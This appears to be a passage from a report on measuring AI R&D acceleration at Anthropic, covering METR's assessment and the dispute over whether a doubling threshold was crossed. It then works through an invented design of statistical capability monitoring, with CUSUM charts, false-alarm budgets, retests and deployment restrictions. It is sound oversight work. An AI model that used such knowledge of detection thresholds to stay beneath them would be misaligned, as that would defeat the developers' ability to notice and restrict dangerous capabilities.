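Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 argues that the trend shifted up once and then continued at its former slope, because Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview. The scores fit this, since a gain of 2.4 points in two months is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. METR's tests before release were also consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although its 38 hard software tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

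But a doubled pace would have produced a gain of 4.7 points, only 2.3 more than observed. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the observed gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the June result was weak evidence against a continuing acceleration.

A fault in a separate test shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Anthropic tested how much models could speed up the training of a small language model, using whatever processor was available. When it repeated the test on one fixed type of processor, Mythos Preview's result rose by 43% and Opus 4.6's by only 2%, so the original set-up had hidden much of the jump between the two models on that test.

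Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the line, which made the explanation by size less convincing. Its score was nominally the highest so far, but Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. This is reasonable, but Anthropic counted Mythos 5, which by the same standard had not clearly beaten Mythos Preview. Because there are so few data points, the company should set the rule for including a model before it sees the model's score.

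A model's score can also change when Anthropic refits the index. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic refitted it with more benchmarks, and the score of Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5. That 1.8-point drop equals about seven weeks of progress at the old rate and is larger than Mythos 5.1's 1.3-point lead over Opus 5 in the same refit. Anthropic points out that such shifts are well within the error bars. A company that wants to compare slopes should still recalculate all the old scores each time, as Anthropic does, and publish the new ratio, which the cards for these three models don't give.

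Meanwhile, Anthropic described its internal measures more cautiously over time. In June, it said AI assistance was "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress, and in the Opus 5 card it said only "short". In the Fable 5.1 card, it referred to early signs of potential acceleration and warned that its indicators lag.

According to the same card, recent models have played a key part in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed, the slope can stay constant while AI does a growing share of the work. Anthropic had reasoned in April that AI could not be accelerating progress unless progress was accelerating overall. This reasoning holds only if the other sources of progress have not weakened.

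The index can also miss gains in the work that matters most here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased model from Anthropic's August report that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. He guesses that Anthropic did not give this model the general skills that most benchmarks reward.

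### METR's estimate and the dispute in November

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reached a different conclusion about the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5, after Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

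One jump does not easily explain this, because a single gain of 5.8 points would raise a full year's progress from 13.6 to 19.4 points, a ratio of 1.4. METR had a year of data after the breakpoint and internal results for unreleased models, so its estimate deserves more weight than the range from April.

Other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the statistical interval. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

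The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That is below 2, but the policy's test is only whether it is *plausible* that a doubling is due in substantial part to automation.

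Anthropic's private figures were also close to the threshold. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

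Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further and argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. Cotra also quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision but accepted the company's other risk judgements for the model.

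With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true ratio could be above or below 2, and waiting for certainty means that more model generations are built at the faster pace. The policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible, and an alert at a ratio of 1.5 would be one example.

For the invented company, with a scatter of 2 points and three models after a breakpoint chosen in advance, a limit of 1.5 would detect a true doubling 91% of the time and raise a false alarm 9% of the time. A limit of 2 would detect a true doubling half the time. The lower alert should not require proof that AI caused the acceleration, because METR took eleven weeks inside the company to find the cause, but it could start that investigation.

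## A full set of thresholds worked out for one model

In this invented example, a developer tests one deployed model every week in four capability domains, such as cyberattacks and biology. Each domain has two tracks, one with a frozen harness and one with the strongest harness the team has found, which makes eight streams of scores. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Setting | Assumed value |
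|---|---|
| Fresh tasks per week in each stream | 100 |
| Baseline pass rate in every stream | 30%, known exactly |
| Gain the team wants to detect quickly | a lasting rise to 40% |
| False alarms allowed, all streams together | 1 per year |
| Price of running one task | $2.50 |
| Cost of investigating one alarm | $20,000 |
| Cost of one week's delay in detecting a gain | $10,000, later 10 and 100 times as much |

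In practice, scores would be higher with the stronger harness and would differ between domains, so each stream would need its own calculation. The plan also uses 41,600 fresh tasks a year, which is too many to write by hand, so the team would have to generate them from templates or draw them from a large private pool.

### From 21 false alarms a year to one

Testing eight streams weekly makes 416 tests a year. At the 5% level, an unchanged model would trigger about 21 false alarms a year. To reduce that to one, each test's false-alarm rate can be only 1/416, or 0.24%.

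In a normal distribution, 0.24% of values lie more than 2.82 standard deviations above the average. The standard error of a weekly score is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.58 points, so the control limit is 30 + 2.82 × 4.58 = 42.9%. If the pass rate rises to 40% and stays there, the score will exceed that limit in about 28% of weeks, so the alarm will take 3.6 weeks on average to go off.

The exact binomial figures are a little worse than the normal approximation. An unchanged model solves 43 or more tasks in 0.40% of weeks, which makes 1.65 false alarms a year, so the limit has to be 44 tasks, which gives 0.88 false alarms a year. At that limit, a rise to 40% raises an alarm in 24% of weeks, after 4.2 weeks on average. The approximation is too optimistic because high scores are slightly more common than it predicts when the pass rate is 30%, and because tasks come in whole numbers.

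A limit of 44 leaves a little of the false-alarm budget unused. The team could lower the limit to 43 in one of the eight streams and still expect only 0.98 false alarms a year. The obvious choice is the stream for the domain where a miss would do the most harm.

These delays apply to a gain in a single stream. If the model itself improves, both tracks of a domain should rise, and the average wait for the first alarm falls to 2.4 weeks. A better harness raises the score in only one track, so the delay stays at 4.2 weeks.

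Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) write in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that most research uses an average run length of 200 or 370 rounds, but the choice should depend on the application and the consequences of each kind of error. They mention a chart of mosquito counts with ten years between false alarms, whether the data are yearly or monthly. If a team sets its target in calendar time like this, it can test more often without getting more false alarms.

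### A CUSUM with the same budget

A CUSUM adds up evidence over several weeks, so it should detect the same rise sooner. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives the amount to subtract for each task. For a rise from 30% to 40%, this is 0.349 per task, or about 35 a week with 100 tasks.

The alarm height has to give each stream an average run length of at least 416 weeks, because eight such streams produce one false alarm a year. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985:

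average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average weekly change in the sum before any reset, measured in standard deviations of the weekly score, and b is the alarm height in the same unit, plus 1.166. For an unchanged model, the sum falls by 5 tasks a week on average, so Δ is −5/4.58 = −1.09. A run length of 416 weeks requires b = 3.16, which corresponds to an alarm height of 9.2 tasks. The sum moves in whole tasks, so this rounds up to 10.

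But Siegmund's formula assumes normally distributed scores. An exact calculation, which follows every value the sum can take from week to week, gives 1.14 false alarms a year at a height of 10 and 0.72 at a height of 11. The team should therefore use 11. The next table compares it with the control limit.

| True pass rate | Control limit, alarm at 44 | CUSUM, alarm at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, no change | 0.88 false alarms a year | 0.72 false alarms a year |
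| 35% | 26 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| 40% | 4.2 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| 50% | 1.1 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

The CUSUM detects small and medium gains faster and produces slightly fewer false alarms. It also reacts to a single very high score, because 46 solved tasks in one week raise the sum from 0 to 11. A separate control limit would therefore add little.

Raising the height by five tasks delays detection of a 10-point gain by about a week and makes false alarms almost ten times rarer. At a height of 16, the team would get a false alarm about once every 13 years.

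A team can simulate the chart instead of using formulas. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) did this for hospitals in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. They simulated 100,000 unchanged series, recorded the highest CUSUM value in each, and set the threshold at the value that only the allowed share of series reached. They prefer to set the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period, because run lengths vary so widely that clinicians find it hard to choose an average. In our example, 0.72 false alarms a year means a 51% chance of at least one in any year.

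Both rules depend on the baseline being exactly 30%. If the team estimates it from 1,000 tasks per stream, the standard error is 1.4 points. A stream whose estimate is 1.4 points too low will raise a false alarm about every two and a half years instead of every 11. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline sample to perform as if the true values were known.

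Shared disturbances such as busy servers have a similar effect. If they typically moved a stream's weekly score by 3 points, the limit of 44 would produce about three false alarms a year.

### What a week of delay costs

The budget of one false alarm a year is an assumption, and whether it is sensible depends on what each error costs. Statisticians call designing a control chart around these costs "economic design". According to *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017), the most popular aim is to minimise the long-run average cost, which Duncan first studied for Shewhart charts in 1956.

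A model in *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, for charts of proportions, adds up the costs of sampling, of investigating alarms and of making defective products before anyone notices a fault. For a deployed AI model, the equivalent of the defective products is the time a more capable model spends in use behind safeguards meant for a weaker one. The yearly total is

expected loss = false alarms × cost of an investigation + weeks of delay × cost per week + cost of testing.

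If we also assume one real 10-point gain a year, the expected loss with the limit of 44 is 0.88 × $20,000 + 4.2 × $10,000 + $104,000, or about $164,000. The next table shows how the best control limit changes as a week's delay becomes more expensive.

| Assumed cost of a week's delay | Best limit | False alarms a year | Average delay | Expected loss | Expected loss at a limit of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
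| $10,000 | 44 | 0.9 | 4.2 weeks | $164,000 | $164,000 |
| $100,000 | 41 | 5.2 | 2.2 weeks | $427,000 | $544,000 |
| $1 million | 38 | 22 | 1.4 weeks | $2.0 million | $4.3 million |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of delay lowers the best limit by only three tasks, because false alarms increase so quickly as the limit drops below 44. If delay costs $1 million a week, the best limit is about the same as the one from the ordinary 5% test we started with. Twenty-two false alarms a year would then be acceptable, if the staff could keep taking them seriously.

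At those stakes, though, buying more tasks is better. Doubling the number to 200 a week adds $104,000 in testing costs. With an alarm at 74 tasks, the expected loss falls from $2.0 million to about $1.6 million, with only about eight false alarms a year. At $10,000 a week, the extra tasks would cost more than they save.

Nobody knows what a week with an undetected dangerous ability costs, but a team can work backwards from its current limit to the cost that would justify it. In this example, a limit of 44 is the best choice only if a week's delay costs between about $6,000 and $17,000. That range may be realistic for software that has become slightly worse, but it looks far too low for a model that has become much better at breaking into networks.

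A team can also set limits on both errors. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay require a minimum run length without a change and a maximum after one, then minimise cost and delay within those bounds. If the developer wants at most one false alarm a year and an average delay of at most three weeks, the CUSUM at 11 qualifies but the control limit of 44 does not.

Published cost formulas may be inaccurate for a CUSUM. Lorenzen and Vance's widely used 1986 formula requires only the two average run lengths. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi compared it with simulations of another type of chart with a memory and found errors of up to 20%. They say the same problem affects the CUSUM. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay used the formula for a CUSUM, so the 43% saving they report over an earlier design would need checking by simulation.

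The usual run length is calculated with the running sum starting at zero, but the sum may already be above zero when a gain arrives. In our example the sum is at zero about 86% of the time, so the true delay should be only slightly shorter than 2.8 weeks.

The interval between tests also matters. The following designs all use the same number of tasks per year. The times start at the gain itself, which can come at any point between two tests, so the weekly figures are half a week shorter than before.

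| Design | False alarms a year | Delay for a rise to 40% | Delay for a rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks every week, alarm at 44 | 0.9 | 3.7 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 400 tasks every four weeks, alarm at 143 | 0.8 | 2.2 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| 100 tasks every week, CUSUM at 11 | 0.7 | 2.3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |

One large test every four weeks detects the 10-point gain sooner than four small ones that the team judges separately. But it is slow to detect a large gain, because the team has to wait for the next test. The weekly CUSUM does well on both sizes of gain.

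### The share of alarms that are real

When an alarm goes off, the team will want to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how often the model actually improves. If every lasting gain eventually raises one alarm, the share is

genuine gains/(genuine gains + false alarms).

The table assumes four gains a year for a product that changes often and one every two years for a stable product. The CUSUM in the last row has a lower alarm height and detects a rise to 40% in 2.0 weeks.

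| Rule | False alarms a year | Real alarms, four gains a year | Real alarms, one gain every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 38 (about the 5% level) | 22 | 15% | 2% |
| Alarm at 44 | 0.88 | 82% | 36% |
| CUSUM at 11 | 0.72 | 85% | 41% |
| CUSUM at 7 | 4.4 | 48% | 10% |

If the model rarely improves, most alarms are false even with the strictest of these rules. The 5% rule would produce 44 false alarms for every real one.

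The same arithmetic applies to a national system that monitors mortality in English hospitals, which Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The system runs a CUSUM chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at around 135 hospital trusts, or about 16,500 charts. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, so chance alone could produce up to 17 alerts a year. Over almost three years there were 255 alerts, of which up to 19% may have been false. The designers chose this low rate because they feared frequent false alarms would destroy confidence in the system.

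In our example, each stream has a 9% chance of a false alarm per year with the CUSUM threshold at 11. A developer with eight charts can tolerate that, but the hospital system would have had around 1,400 false alerts a year at the same rate.

### A confirming test on fresh tasks

A second test can remove most of the false alarms before they reach the experts. Suppose the team runs 400 fresh tasks in the same stream after every alarm, at a cost of $1,000, and confirms the alarm if the model solves at least 136 of them (34%). An unchanged model reaches that score 4.7% of the time, and a model whose success rate has risen to 40% reaches it 99.4% of the time.

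As in the search for the best harness, the retest needs new tasks, and the scores that caused the alarm must not count towards its result. When an unchanged model crosses the limit of 44, its score averages 45 that week and returns to about 30 the next. If an engineer had changed something in between, the change would seem to have lowered the score by 15 points.

The hospital study has the same problem. The risk of death fell by 61% in the nine months after an alert, but Cecil and colleagues warn that part of the fall may be a return to normal after an unlucky period.

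If the second test takes a week, the results are as follows.

| Rule | False alarms that reach the experts | Delay for a rise to 40% | Real alarms, four gains a year | Real alarms, one gain every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM at 11, no second test | 0.72 a year | 2.8 weeks | 85% | 41% |
| CUSUM at 11, then 400 tasks | 0.03 a year | 3.8 weeks | 99% | 94% |
| CUSUM at 7, then 400 tasks | 0.21 a year | 3.0 weeks | 95% | 71% |

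The last row seems the best compromise. Its sensitive first alarm makes up for most of the week that the second test takes, and the experts see a false alarm only about once in five years.

Whether a week-long second test is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay. If delay costs $100,000 a week and there is one gain a year, the CUSUM at 11 without a second test has an expected loss of about $298,000, not counting the weekly tests. The CUSUM at 7 with a week-long second test has an expected loss of $314,000, because the added delay costs slightly more than the avoided investigations save. Finishing the second test in a day would lower that loss to $228,000, so the team should keep 400 unused tasks ready in every domain and enough computing capacity to run them at once.

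The 400-task retest can also miss a real but smaller gain. If the pass rate has risen only to 35%, the retest confirms the rise just 68% of the time. A second alarm in the same stream within six months should therefore lead to a larger retest. The hospital system withholds repeat alerts within nine months because the hospital already knows about the problem, but a retest that fails to confirm a gain doesn't rule one out. A second alarm isn't proof of a gain either, since an unchanged stream also produces one within six months 24% of the time. A retest with 1,000 tasks and a limit of 325 would confirm a rise to 35% about 95% of the time and cost $2,500.

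Someone also has to check that the marking program has not become more lenient and that the new tasks are no easier than the old ones, because a second test can't rule out either fault.

### From a retest to restrictions

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a written plan for what to do after an alarm. Xie lists possible responses for language models: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature. A developer can order such responses by severity, so that weak evidence leads to a small one. The times and costs in the table are assumptions.

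| Step | What starts it | What the team does | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | CUSUM reaches 7 | checks logs and marking program, runs 400 fresh tasks | 1 day, $1,000 |
| Expert study | at least 136 of the 400 solved | reads transcripts, tries stronger harnesses, judges how close the model is to the critical level | 3 weeks, $20,000 |
| Restriction | the experts can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level | limits access until stronger safeguards are ready | 1 day if prepared |

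The strength of the response should depend on how high the score is, not on whether the rise is statistically significant. A statistically certain rise from 30% to 35% can be harmless, while a jump to 60% may require urgent action before anyone understands it. Suppose the alert threshold is 55%, including the safety buffer. If the model solves at least 220 of the 400 retest tasks, the developer should impose temporary limits immediately, then use the expert study to decide whether to lift them.

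O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe five kinds of restriction in *Deployment corrections*. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or filter outputs, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to build autonomous agents on its model. Some people then use the agents for a political destabilisation campaign. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers who need the model for critical services.

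That scenario is a good argument for milder measures than a shutdown. A request limit affects an attacker who needs thousands of attempts much more than a customer who asks a few questions a day. It is also easy to reverse, so a false alarm does less damage. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that such restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public.

Before an alarm goes off, the developer needs to decide who has the authority to restrict the model, state in customer contracts that it may be restricted, and arrange fallback systems for customers who depend on it. Bova and colleagues warn that competition between laboratories can stop people from acting on sound test results. A rule that specifies in advance what step to take and who takes it makes this less likely.

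With this plan, the experts reach their conclusion about five weeks after a rise to 40%. Detection takes two of those weeks and the study takes three, so a faster study will save more time than a better chart. In the hospital system, notifying a hospital takes three months after the deaths cross the threshold, and the regulator finishes its investigation after about nine months.

### What to recalculate after a change

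Most of these settings depend on the baseline. The table shows what each kind of change affects.

| Change | Settings to recalculate | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | baseline, control limit and CUSUM in all eight streams, after the team has recorded any gain | the old baseline until then, and the alert threshold |
| New frozen harness | baseline and limits in the four frozen streams | the size of the jump, from running both harnesses side by side |
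| New strongest harness | baseline and limits in the four strongest-harness streams | the jump, which counts as a gain in what the system can do |
| New kind of task in one domain | baseline and limits in both tracks, the score that matches the critical level, and the alert threshold | settings in the other domains |
| More domains or tracks | false-alarm budget for each stream | baselines |
| More tasks per week | all control limits, CUSUM settings and testing costs | baselines and the false-alarm budget |

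If a new model raises the baseline to 45%, the control limit moves from 44 to 60 tasks, and the CUSUM subtracts 50 a week instead of 35. Without a second test, the CUSUM's alarm height has to rise from 11 to 12 to keep false alarms to at most one a year. The retest limit also has to change, because nearly every retest at 45% would exceed the old limit of 136.

Adding a fifth domain makes ten streams and 520 tests a year. The CUSUM threshold of 11 would then produce 0.90 false alarms a year, so it can stay at 11. The control limit of 44 would produce 1.1 a year, so it has to rise to 45.

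Zwetsloot and colleagues also recommend regularly checking whether the original baseline still fits recent data that raised no alarm. This makes sense for a factory, but a safety team should not automatically adopt the newer average, because that could erase a slow gain from the chart. If recent scores average 33%, the team should first retest the model on 1,000 fresh tasks and look for a cause. It can then set a new baseline, but should keep the 3-point rise on record and still compare the score with the same alert threshold.
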